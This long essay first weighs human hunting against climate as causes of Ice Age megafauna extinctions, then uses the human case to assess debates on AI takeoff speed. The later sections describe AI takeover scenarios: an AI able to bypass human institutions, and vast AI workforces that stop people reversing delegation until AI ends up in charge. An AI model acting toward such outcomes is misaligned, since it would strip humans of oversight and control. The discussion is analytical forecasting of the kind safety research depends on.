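Australia lost every land species above 50 kg. The Americas lost all their elephant relatives, ground sloths and horses. Africa lost an elephant species, a giant buffalo and a giant warthog, although people often think of it as intact.

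On every continent, large animals died out far more often than small ones. Hardly any mammal species weighing between 1 and 9 kg died out on the mainland, and few species of plants or sea animals did. The main exceptions were animals that depended on the large ones, such as large scavenging birds and dung beetles. Dembitzer and colleagues found that larger-brained species survived somewhat more often, but body size mattered much more. According to Svenning and colleagues, no other extinction in the last 66 million years shows such a strong bias towards large animals. The bias is consistent with hunting but doesn't prove that hunting was the cause, because large animals breed slowly, so they are vulnerable to anything that raises their death rate.

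### Paul Martin's hypothesis

Some naturalists blamed hunters for these extinctions as early as 1799. Others blamed the biblical flood, sudden glaciation or gradual climate change. Nobody could date the extinctions well enough to choose between these explanations until radiocarbon dating became available in the mid-twentieth century. In the 1960s Paul Martin, a geoscientist at the University of Arizona, used the new dates to argue that people with specialised hunting weapons had quickly killed off large animals as they spread around the world. His argument became known as the overkill hypothesis.

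Martin proposed an extreme version for North America, which he called "blitzkrieg". He argued that people moved rapidly south, killing mammoths, mastodons and other large prey, and that most of the megafauna was gone within about 1,000 years. In a simulation he published with James Mosimann in 1975, the descendants of 100 hunters spread from Canada to the Gulf of Mexico within a few centuries.

Svenning and colleagues defend the overkill hypothesis, that human hunting caused the extinctions, but reject the "blitzkrieg" version, in which animals died out soon after people arrived. Kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years, and mammoths survived on the mainland of Siberia and North America until well after the last ice age. On their account, hunting was unsustainable but could take thousands of years to wipe out a species, and it became a greater threat to animals as the human population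 grew and its technology improved.

The overkill hypothesis has to explain why Africa lost fewer species, since people have lived there longest. Martin suggested that African animals had time to adapt as human ancestors slowly became better hunters, while animals in Australia and the Americas had not learned to fear people when skilled hunters arrived. Such fearlessness has been deadly in historical times. The Falkland Islands wolf, for example, was so tame that people could hold out meat in one hand and stab it with the other, and it was extinct by the late 1870s. But mainland animals already had lions or wolves to fear, and it is unclear which adaptations protected African species. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review, says that researchers often cite prey naivety without defining it clearly or giving direct evidence for it.

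Africa may also have already lost its most vulnerable animals. The largest tortoises disappeared first in Africa, then in mainland Eurasia, then in Australia and the Americas, and finally on islands, roughly the order in which human ancestors and then modern humans arrived. Diseases that had evolved alongside people may also have kept the human population lower in Africa. These explanations are compatible, but researchers proposed them knowing that Africa had lost fewer species, so the survival of its large animals supports overkill less strongly than a successful prediction would.

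### How light hunting can end a species

It may seem unlikely that scattered bands with spears could wipe out a species across a continent. But suppose that a species has 100,000 members, can grow by at most 4% a year, and loses 5% a year to hunters. It then shrinks by 1% a year, and the number left after *t* years is

$$N_t = 100{,}000\,(1+0.04-0.05)^t = 100{,}000\times 0.99^t$$

This falls below one after

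$$t=\frac{\ln 100{,}000}{-\ln 0.99}\approx 1{,}150 \text{ years}$$

A species that can grow by 40% a year survives the same hunting, which kills 5% of the population annually. Its growth slows as it fills the available land, until births only replace the animals lost to hunting and other causes. If the growth rate falls in proportion to crowding, the population settles at 1 − 0.05/0.40, or 87.5%, of the number that the land can support. Hunting that kills the same share of every species can therefore wipe out mammoths while only slightly reducing the number of deer.

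Small changes in hunting make a big difference to the slow breeder:

| Share killed each year | Years until fewer than one is left | Total killed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | Survives | No limit |
| 5% | 1,150 | 500,000 |
| 6% | 570 | 300,000 |
| 20% | 66 | 125,000 |

Killing 5% a year doesn't require many hunters. If 400 bands of 25 people hunted the species, each band would have to kill about one animal a month at first. After about 230 years, when only 10,000 animals were left, each band would need to kill just over one a year.

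The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that hunters still kill 5% of the animals a year when few are left. A predator that eats only one kind of prey usually starves or moves away before it catches the last one. People can live on plants and smaller game, so their population does not have to fall with the mammoths, and they can still kill any mammoth they meet. But they might stop looking for mammoths once other food is easier to find, which could let the last few survive.

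In John Alroy's 2001 simulation of North America, the number of hunters depended on the available food. He assumed that the human population grew slowly and that hunters took prey at random, without seeking out the largest species. The simulation correctly predicted the survival or extinction of 32 of 41 species of large plant-eater, and the extinctions took on the order of 1,000 years. The simple calculation gave a similar figure, but the agreement means little because the 4% and 5% are only illustrative.

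Alroy's result is good evidence that hunting would have been enough to cause the extinctions, but weaker evidence that it did cause them. Any cause that raised death rates for all species would affect slow breeders most, so it could produce a similar list of extinct species. Barry Brook and David Bowman also showed in 2002 that the results of such simulations depend heavily on how naive the prey are assumed to be.

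Two recent conference abstracts describe a much larger model. In one, *Quantifying the effects of climate change and human predation on the extinction*, Timmermann, Venugopal and Raia (2025) report simulating 2,178 mammal species worldwide, including humans. Predators grow by eating prey, species compete, animals spread into neighbouring areas, and the food supply changes with a simulated past climate. No megafauna went extinct when the researchers switched off human hunting. In simulations that included hunting, warming at the end of the ice age sped up the extinctions by making key parts of Eurasia more suitable for people.

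A poster abstract from the following year gives climate a larger role. Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*, say that harsh conditions at the height of the last ice age favoured the decline, but that the spread of "culturally advanced modern humans" was crucial in turning it into extinction. Researchers can remove people from a model while leaving the climate unchanged, which is an advantage over comparing dates. But the results depend on how much hunting they assume and how well the model represents each species' response to climate, and conference abstracts do not give enough detail to judge either.

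### Moa and mammoths

The best-documented case of overkill is the extinction of the moa, a group of nine species of flightless bird in New Zealand. The largest weighed more than 200 kg. Polynesians settled the islands in the thirteenth century, and Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the settlers had exterminated the moa within about 150 years. At the peak of moa hunting, New Zealand had fewer than 1,500 people, or less than one for every 100 square kilometres. Also in 2014, Morten Allentoft and colleagues studied DNA from four of the species and found no sign that their numbers were falling before people came.

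No ice age was ending in the thirteenth century, so climate is a poor alternative explanation for the moa's extinction. The moa also show that a very sparse human population can destroy large animals quickly. But they had evolved without land mammals that hunted them, and they had nowhere to retreat to. Unlike typical foragers, the settlers came from a farming and seafaring people, planted gardens and kept dogs. Mammoths lived on continents and grew up avoiding predators, so they were probably harder to wipe out.

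People did eat mammoths. Clovis people, named after a type of stone spear point, lived in North America about 13,000 years ago. In 2024 James Chatters and colleagues published a chemical analysis of the only known Clovis skeleton, that of an 18-month-old child from Montana. The child was still partly breastfed, so its bones provided evidence of its mother's diet. Mammoth was her largest source of protein, followed by elk and then bison or camel, while small mammals contributed almost nothing. Of the other meat-eaters in the comparison, the scimitar cat, which specialised in mammoths, had the diet most like hers.

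This is the most direct evidence yet of what Clovis people ate, and it counts against the idea that they only occasionally killed large animals. But it shows only one woman's diet, and other groups may have eaten differently. Remains from early settlements elsewhere often include plants, fish and small game. Some archaeologists also doubt that people designed Clovis points specifically for big animals.

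### The missing kill sites

If people killed hundreds of thousands of large animals, one might expect to find many butchered skeletons. The archaeologists Donald Grayson and David Meltzer have long argued that North America has too few. In 2015 they accepted only 15 sites there as good evidence that people had killed or scavenged extinct mammals. The sites included five of the roughly 37 genera, or groups of closely related species, that North America lost. Most of the sites contained mammoths or mastodons.

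Martin replied that a rapid massacre would leave few traces. American Scientist's *Investigating a Mega-Mystery* (2005) reports that Grayson and Meltzer called this reply "faith-based" science. Martin's reasoning was sound for rapid extinctions. In the table above, hunters who take 20% a year kill 125,000 animals before the species dies out, while those who take 5% kill four times as many, because the animals keep breeding for longer. But his reply is less useful to someone who thinks the extinctions took thousands of years.

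Defenders of slow overkill therefore rely more on the argument that bones rarely survive. If archaeologists eventually find one kill in every 100,000, 500,000 kills would leave five known sites. Nobody knows the true fraction, but researchers can compare extinct animals with others that people certainly hunted. Todd Surovell and Nicole Waguespack found in 2008 that North America has surprisingly many known mammoth and mastodon kills, given how briefly people lived alongside these animals. The 2025 review concludes that there is still little agreement on how many kill sites the overkill hypothesis requires.

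In an earlier study with Jeffrey Brantingham, Surovell and Waguespack used the location of kill sites instead of their number. They reasoned that if hunters wiped out elephants and their relatives, kill sites should appear mainly along the moving edge of human settlement, because few of the animals would survive behind it. If climate was the main cause, people and elephants should have lived together for longer, leaving kill sites behind the edge too. The dates and locations of 41 sites in Africa, Eurasia and the Americas matched the first pattern. This is useful evidence that hunters wiped out elephants and their relatives, but it cannot show that people also wiped out animals with no kill sites.

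### What climate can explain

The extinctions overlapped with large changes in climate, including the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, and the warming that followed. Anyone who attributes the extinctions to climate has to explain why earlier changes did not cause as many. The climate had alternated between long ice ages and warm periods for about a million years, and several earlier ice ages were colder or had larger ice sheets. Elephants and their relatives lived continuously in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they disappeared from both. Many of the extinct species were also adaptable. One South American relative of the elephant ate grass in some places and fed on trees and shrubs in others.

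The timing of extinctions on islands is also hard to attribute to climate. Ground sloths disappeared from most of mainland America around the end of the ice age, but their relatives in the Antilles survived for several thousand more years, until around the time people arrived. Climate could still kill isolated populations. The mammoths on St Paul Island, off Alaska, died out about 5,600 years ago, when no people lived there. Rising seas had shrunk the island, and the mammoths probably ran out of fresh water.

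The DNA of living animals provides evidence that doesn't depend on finding fossils. An animal inherits one copy of most of its genome from each parent, and in a small population the two copies tend to share a more recent ancestor. Geneticists can estimate the age of this shared ancestry at many points in the genome to reconstruct how the population's size changed. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) used this method on 139 surviving species and reports declines in 126 of them (91%), with larger species declining more. In the overall model, populations fell by about 3% between a million and 50,000 years ago, and then by about 89% in the last 50,000 years.

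The researchers also fitted a model of temperature and rainfall to each species' population between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago, and used it to predict the population after that. The predictions became steadily worse towards the present, as populations shrank far below the predicted level. When the researchers compared 32 models over the whole period, the most accurate one was based only on the arrival of people, not on climate.

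This is strong evidence that something unusual happened to large animals in the last 50,000 years, but it is less clear that arriving hunters explain it everywhere. Decline accelerated at different times in different regions, from 76,000 to 32,000 years ago. Even the latest of these dates is well before most archaeologists think people reached the Americas. This mismatch may not be serious, because the method tends to spread a sudden change over a longer period and its dates depend on estimates of mutation rates and generation times. But a model in which populations only decline after a certain date would also fit well if some other lasting change had happened around then.

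The evidence for climate as a cause is better in particular regions. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (Raia, Castiglione et al., 2026) reports that open spruce parkland declined around the Great Lakes during the Younger Dryas, a cold spell from about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago, and that this probably contributed to the loss of mammoths and mastodons there. In South America, grazing animals disappeared where forest replaced cold grassland. In Eurasia, the height of the last ice age drove out warm-adapted animals such as the straight-tusked elephant and the hippopotamus. Raia and colleagues still consider climate clearly insufficient as the sole cause. They think an unstable climate followed by the arrival of people may have repeatedly left animals prone to extinction.

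Svenning and colleagues doubt that such regional matches are strong evidence that climate caused the declines. The climate changed so often that a decline in almost any period will coincide with some change, and surviving species also moved or became scarcer in response to climate. They also cite spores of a dung fungus, which roughly indicate how many large plant-eaters lived near a lake. In eastern North America the spores declined before the Younger Dryas cold spell, so the cold cannot have started the decline, though it could have killed off some of the remaining animals.

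Two studies of North America reached different conclusions. In 2021 Mathew Stewart and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to estimate changes in human and animal populations, and found that large animals declined as temperatures fell but had no consistent relationship with the number of people. In 2023 Robin O'Keefe and colleagues published 172 new dates from the La Brea tar pits in Los Angeles. Seven extinct species had disappeared from the area by 12,900 years ago, after a period of warming, drying and huge fires. The researchers suspect that people helped start the fires in a landscape that was already becoming easier to burn. If so, people were partly responsible even where they did not kill the animals directly, and neither hunting nor climate adequately describes the cause.

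### Australia

The dispute over Australia is mainly about dates. In 2001 Richard Roberts and colleagues estimated that its large animals died out across the continent about 46,000 years ago, within several thousand years of when most researchers thought people had arrived. At two sites, spores of dung fungi declined around 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much. But about a third of the extinct species have no direct dates, and some of the others may have died out much earlier.

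Much of the argument has concerned Cuddie Springs in New South Wales, where stone tools lie in the same layers as bones of *Diprotodon*, a two-tonne marsupial, and *Genyornis*, a large flightless bird. The layers are 36,000 to 30,000 years old. If the bones are the same age, people lived alongside these animals for 10,000 years or more, which rules out rapid overkill there. In 2005 Clive Trueman and Judith Field argued that the bones belonged in these layers because they had absorbed a distinctive mixture of rare elements from the surrounding soil. Roberts had strong reservations about using this method on bones so young. In 2010 Rainer Grün and colleagues analysed bones and teeth from the site more directly and concluded that older remains had become mixed into younger sediment.

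No site in Australia provides clear evidence that people killed large animals. The best indirect evidence is burnt eggshell from the bird *Genyornis*. In 2016 Gifford Miller and colleagues reported that the burn patterns looked more like the result of cooking than of wildfire. People can wipe out a slow-breeding bird by taking its eggs, even if they don't hunt the adults. This makes a human role plausible for one species, but the case for a human role in extinctions across Australia still rests mostly on their timing.

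### A divided field

The 2025 review examined 360 papers, published from 1959 to 2024, on the extinctions. Of these, 82 gave humans as the main cause, 82 gave climate and 71 gave a combination, while about a third gave no main cause. Opinion differs by field. In ecology journals, 36% of papers gave humans as the main cause and 17% gave climate, whereas in journals on recent geological history the figures were 15% and 31%. Most archaeology papers (58%) gave no main cause.

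These counts do not mean that the evidence is evenly balanced, because many papers cover only one region or species. Climate might explain the loss of reindeer from a valley without explaining why elephants disappeared from three continents. Nearly all papers about islands and most global studies attribute extinctions to people, while papers about the Arctic tend to attribute them to climate. The share of papers favouring climate has fallen from 44% in 2010–2014 to 28% in recent years, but the share favouring mixed explanations has grown more than the share favouring purely human ones.

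The review also objects that global studies combine poor fossil dates and sometimes contain avoidable errors. These problems are a good reason to distrust precise estimates of how much people contributed, but they do less to explain why the losses were so concentrated among large animals, followed the spread of people across the world, and had no equivalent in earlier ice ages. Svenning and colleagues go too far when they find little support for any major influence of climate, but people were probably the main cause worldwide. This conclusion is strongest for islands and weakest for Australia.

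### Power without states or intent

If hunting was the main cause, small foraging bands drove dozens of species to extinction without states, writing, metal or science. They did not have to intend this, or even notice it. In the worked example, the herd shrinks by about a fifth in 25 years. An old hunter might remember when mammoths were more common, but nobody would live long enough to see the whole decline.

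Chapman would then be wrong by tens of thousands of years about when humans became powerful. No chimpanzee population has wiped out a continent's largest animals. But he could still be right that the change came from culture. Human brains had reached about their present size long before most of these extinctions, and Neanderthals, whose brains were just as large, hunted elephants without wiping them out. The people who did wipe out large animals already had cumulative culture. They needed boats to reach Australia and warm clothing to live in Siberia, and they had learned how to make weapons and hunt from earlier generations. Some researchers think a change in human behaviour explains why extinctions became so much more severe. An inherited mental change may have caused this change in behaviour, but nobody has identified one.

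The extinctions are therefore evidence that an intelligent species can gain destructive power from fairly simple technology, but not that intelligence brings such power automatically or quickly. They took about 150 years in New Zealand and thousands of years on the continents. Like the modern miners and farmers who endanger gorillas, foragers could destroy a species more easily than they could control it. They could not have bred mammoths at will, and they may not have been able to save them even if they had noticed the decline, since no band could stop the others from hunting.

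The lesson changes if climate caused much of the decline. Suppose that a drier climate cuts a species' growth from 4% a year to 2%, and hunters take 3%. The herd could survive either one alone, but together they shrink it by 1% a year, and it dies out in the same 1,150 years. Hunters would then not have had the power to destroy a healthy population, and Chapman's view of early humans would be closer to the truth on the continents. The clearest examples of human power before cities would be on islands, against animals such as the moa. But the hunters would also have needed less of an advantage to cause an extinction, because they only had to add a small loss to a population that climate had already weakened.

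## What the rise of humans implies about the speed of AI progress

The extinctions took many human lifetimes but were fast by the standard of evolution. Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, and most of the large animals that people may have wiped out disappeared in the last 1% of that time. If AI develops in a similar way, it could stay fairly weak for years and then become far more powerful than people before they can respond. Writers on AI use the term "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They disagree about whether the human case is evidence that the takeoff will be fast.

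### A brain four times as large

The simplest argument for a fast takeoff starts from brain size. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, with few known changes in design, yet only humans have been to the Moon. AI developers can scale up much faster than evolution did. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, computing power grows fivefold each year, and at that rate a fourfold increase takes about ten months. If AI gained as much from the increase as primates did, it could go from the equivalent of a chimpanzee to the equivalent of a human within a year.

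Yudkowsky's version of the argument doesn't depend on brain size. His 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that we can learn very little from the fourfold size difference between human and chimpanzee brains, because most of what separates the two species is almost certainly in how the brain works. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a bigger brain alone had made *Australopithecus*, an early small-brained hominin, as clever as a human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

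He also thinks the growth of the brain shows that hominins kept benefiting from extra thinking. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain that did the same amount of thinking with less energy. Hominin brains became more efficient but grew anyway. This is a good argument that hominins had not reached a point of sharply diminishing returns. But if larger brains were useful because there was more and more culture to learn, the growth of the brain doesn't show that better reasoning would have been useful without the culture.

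In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky added an argument from genes, in comments on an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Natural selection adds genes slowly, and it favoured those that helped human ancestors chip handaxes and outwit one another, yet the resulting brains can also build nuclear power stations. He concluded that a fairly small change to an ape's brain can improve its performance at a huge range of tasks at once. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment.

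The human case shows that such a change is possible, but not how suddenly engineers would find one, because they work very differently from natural selection.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) rests on that difference. He points out that a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on technology, science or accumulated culture. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but evolution could have failed to select for them because they didn't help chimpanzees survive. Evolution also doesn't select for skills that will matter only to an animal's distant descendants. And it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, even if their group gains a great deal.

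What evolution selects for can also change quickly. Once some hominins had a little culture worth learning, evolution began to select for the ability to learn it. On this account, humans improved steadily at whatever selection favoured at the time, and their power over the world jumped because evolution had not selected for it before. Christiano adds that humans are better than chimpanzees even at what chimpanzees evolved to do, but by a much smaller margin.

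AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. If an ability would make an AI much more useful, they will try to add it as early as possible, even in a crude and expensive form, so usefulness should rise more smoothly than it did among apes. Christiano therefore expects a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate, so even this takeoff would be faster than any past growth of the world economy.

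Yudkowsky accepts that progress should look somewhat different when people aim for generality, but he thinks Christiano is arguing from ignorance, because showing that evolution differs from engineering doesn't show that engineering will be smooth. Christiano's forecast also requires an AI that is general enough to double the economy in four years but not to build a much better AI in that time. Yudkowsky doubts that any such system will exist for long. He also expects regulation to keep weaker AI from having much effect on growth, so that the economy stays close to its usual path until an AI can bypass human institutions.

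He gives other examples of inventions that arrived suddenly. No cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and the Wright brothers' prototypes were not simply slower aeroplanes. These examples show that a nearly finished invention can have almost no effect. But he chose them because they were sudden, and the research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for such jumps and found that they were rare.

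His most useful comparison is with a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads to 0.999 further neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, and if each leads to 1.001, it grows without limit. Progress behaves the same way in the model where each discovery leads to *R* others. Gradual improvement in an AI's ability to improve itself could therefore take it past the point where its progress starts to compound instead of fading out.

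Crossing that point doesn't make the growth fast, though. At 1.001, doubling takes

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.001}\approx 693$$

rounds. If an AI needs an hour to turn one improvement into the next, that is about 29 days. If each round requires a month of experiments, it is about 58 years. A threshold in self-improvement supports a fast takeoff only when the rounds are short or the AI goes well beyond the threshold.

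### Why other animals lack advanced culture

Christiano's reply depends on evolution having missed something that would have been useful to apes. The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this assumption in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He grants that chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills and asks why they have so little language, imitation and teaching. He considers three explanations and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

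| Why other species lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate | Whose view it favours |
|---|---:|---|
| It isn't very useful until other mental skills are good enough | 40% | Yudkowsky's |
| It would be useful, but evolution doesn't select for it directly | 45% | Christiano's |
| It is too complex to evolve until other mental skills are good enough | 15% | Yudkowsky's |

In support of the first explanation, Ngo cites Lewis and Laland's work on copying accuracy, where a small gain in accuracy can make a skill last much longer. Culture may also be more useful in larger groups. Either way, the value of culture could rise abruptly while other abilities improved steadily, and something similar could happen in AI.

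The second explanation is plausible because an animal that can talk gains nothing if no other animal can understand it. Listeners also have to trust speakers, and speakers need something in return. But Ngo points out that animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar problems, often starting among relatives. He still gives this explanation the highest probability, because he can imagine people breeding chimpanzees for useful cultural skills within a few thousand years. The third explanation fits the fact that human infants learn language easily, since they may be relying on abilities that took a long time to evolve. Kanzi, a bonobo who heard English from infancy but never produced much grammar, is also some evidence for it.

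Ngo then sums up the dispute in two questions. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. He is pessimistic about developers because the field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

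A late discovery might matter more in AI than in other fields because computing power keeps growing. If a new idea doubles what a system gets out of its hardware, it adds 10 units of performance to a system that had 10 and 1,000 to one that had 1,000. A field that overlooks the idea for a decade would see a much larger jump when somebody finds it. Developers may also be unable to train directly for usefulness. They may train on whatever they can measure and hope the skills carry over, in which case they would be selecting for something other than usefulness, much as evolution did.

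One commenter inferred from Ngo's figures that he should be about 85% confident that Christiano's argument fails. If the argument needs both answers to be yes, and the answers are independent, the chance that it fails is

$$1-0.5\times0.3=0.85$$

Without the assumption of independence, the figure could be between 70% and 100%. Ngo had nevertheless become only slightly more confident in a very fast takeoff. He explained that his post rebutted a rebuttal of one piece of support for the original claim, and that confidence falls at each level.

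Becoming more confident that the human case is relevant to AI can change an estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff only slightly. Suppose someone would put that chance at 20% if the human case were irrelevant and at 40% if it were relevant. Raising the probability that it is relevant from 50% to 85% would raise their overall estimate from 30% to 37%.

Other commenters found a worse problem with the calculation. A yes to the first question might favour Yudkowsky, because if simple changes turn an ape into something like a human, simple changes might also transform an AI. Ngo clarified that he wanted to know whether human progress was sudden because evolution took an odd route or because any route would include a jump. One critic replied that Christiano's point would hold even if developers were as clumsy as evolution, because they would still be selecting for usefulness. The critic also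 thought better understanding could make progress less smooth, as it did with nuclear weapons. Ngo's 30% therefore measures developers' foresight more than the smoothness of AI progress.

### If culture made the difference

The cultural intelligence hypothesis gives Christiano's argument a more specific mechanism. A post on LessWrong applies it to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Apes had little culture to learn, so there was little pressure to get better at learning it, and their culture didn't grow because they learned so little. Once human ancestors escaped this trap, their skills and knowledge grew together. A language model doesn't have this problem, because it has most of what people have written from the start. Developers can gradually improve its ability to use that text, while the text itself changes slowly.

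This is a good reason not to expect AI to make the jump humans made for the same reason they did. The post says the ability to use all this knowledge might itself arrive suddenly, but considers that unlikely. Its argument also applies only until AI contributes substantially to human knowledge, because that knowledge could then grow as fast as AI can add to it.

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that human progress accelerated because people began to pass on more of what they learned during their lives. In other species, most of that learning dies with the animal, and the next generation inherits little except genes. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. He estimates that even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of that learning, it advances about 100,000 times as fast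 as genetic evolution.

Pope thinks AI training has no comparable waste. Developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model, whereas evolution in effect tested millions of small learners and deleted each one. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but reusing the old work would help little because, if each model uses five times as much computing power as the one before, all the earlier models together used only a quarter as much as the newest one.

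Pope's mechanism is more convincing than his figure of 100,000, which is a rough estimate because nobody knows how a tiny change in one brain compares with a generation of natural selection. One possible objection is that AI systems also lose much of what they work out while doing a task, so a better way to keep that learning could produce a similar but smaller jump. Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data. He expects it to be less abrupt than the human case, and he thinks people should judge it from evidence about AI.

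The same facts about culture also support an opposite reading. If the ability to accumulate culture is all or nothing, as in the threshold model, the human case shows that the development of minds can include sharp thresholds. In a published 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky inferred that the history of AI will probably contain strange thresholds too, and that people expect it to be smooth only because they don't yet know the details.

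Someone can accept this threshold and still argue that progress will be slow because people have already crossed it. An AI that accumulated knowledge slightly faster than people would join the human economy as a very good researcher and have no reason to build a separate civilisation from nothing. Yudkowsky considered a version of this objection in 2013 and suggested that humans might be only 1% of the way across the threshold, since they cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another. But he acknowledged that the first 1% might bring most of the benefit. A thousand individuals who share a little knowledge could outdo a hundred million who share none, but a thousand who share everything perfectly might still lose to a hundred million who share a little. In reply, he asked why the printing press and the Industrial Revolution had such large effects if speech had already brought most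 of the gain.

Ngo expected few thresholds in AI's impact for a different reason, which is that people will do whatever AI cannot. An AI that writes good programs but tests them badly is still useful to someone who can test them. He thinks human culture would also have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had been there to teach it. This argument is persuasive while people and AI work together, but less so as AI takes over the remaining human steps, because removing the last slow step from a process can speed it up far more than removing any earlier one.

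### What AI progress has looked like so far

AI progress since 2023 is a partial test of these arguments. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Models of the older kind improved by 6 points a year.

The change came with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The best score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 136.6 in September, with OpenAI's o1-mini, and to 142.7 in December, with o1. At the older rate, that gain of almost 13 points in six months would have taken about two years. In the following year and a half, no new record beat the previous one by much more than 3 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, gives a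 frontier score of 174. That would be well ahead of the trend if it dates from 2026, but Globaia also puts GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's table gives 126, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the speed-up was limited to this index. Three of its four measures accelerated. The pattern that best predicted later results was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast, though several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. These three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models to succeed. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had little data from before reasoning models. This fits Ngo's warning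 that developers improve what they can measure.

Scores on single tests have risen much more suddenly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules players have to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation later reported scores of 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with software OpenAI designed to manage its working notes.

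A jump like this can come from steady progress. In the method that Epoch uses for its mathematics index, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Let *a* be 1, and suppose that ability starts 5 units below the difficulty and rises by 2 units at a time. The success rate then goes from 0.7% to 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. Most of the visible improvement happens in two of the four steps, although every step is the same size.

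The ARC-AGI-3 scores roughly follow this curve. The natural logarithm of the odds of success rose by about 4.5 in the four months to July and by about 1.4 in the next six weeks, which is roughly one unit a month in both periods. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, and the formula is only an approximation because the test also rewards players for using few moves. But these results can be explained without a sudden change in the models' underlying ability. On a broader index of tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored 6 points higher than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and only tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

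Christiano's side can cite steady progress on the index, particularly the lack of any large jump after 2024. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the abilities of GPT-3, an early language model, were some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. Yudkowsky's side can cite the arrival of reasoning models, a change in method that brought both a jump and a lasting increase in the speed of progress. These gains were far smaller than the change from ape to human, but they came even though developers had been trying to make AI useful all along.

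Neither side can claim much more, because an index of test scores doesn't measure power over the world. Each additional point might add more power than the last, and combining many tests smooths out jumps in any one of them. Yudkowsky also expects AI's economic effects to look fairly unremarkable until AI crosses a dangerous threshold, so years of steady scores are only weak evidence against his view. This makes his view harder to refute, which is a weakness in a forecast.

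The record is more informative about whether one developer could get far ahead of the others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 exchange on that question. Robin Hanson, an economist, compared a self-improving AI project to the team of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He foresaw much of modern computing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought that when an AI redesigned itself, each improvement would help with the next much more directly than it had for Engelbart's team.

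So far, leads have been short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model has led for as long. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, passed o1-mini's score within about four months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This favours Hanson, but a four-month lead would matter much more if AI began to improve as much in weeks as it now does in years.

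### Gradual progress has no built-in limit

Even if an argument for a slow takeoff is right about how fast AI will improve, it doesn't settle how far AI will go. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, where he compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest. Every spot on it is only slightly higher or lower than the next, but the face is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down. Tom Davidson, whose forecast he discusses, expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

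Christiano thinks people could lose control of AI even if progress is gradual. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagines people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, which together would be much more powerful than humans and could stop anyone who tried to reverse the arrangement. He and Yudkowsky both think that AI could end up in charge, but they disagree about what the world would look like before then.

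Slower progress gives people more chances to notice mistakes and correct them while they still can. But to use those chances, they have to recognise the danger and be able to act together.

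## Whether AI systems can build up a culture of their own

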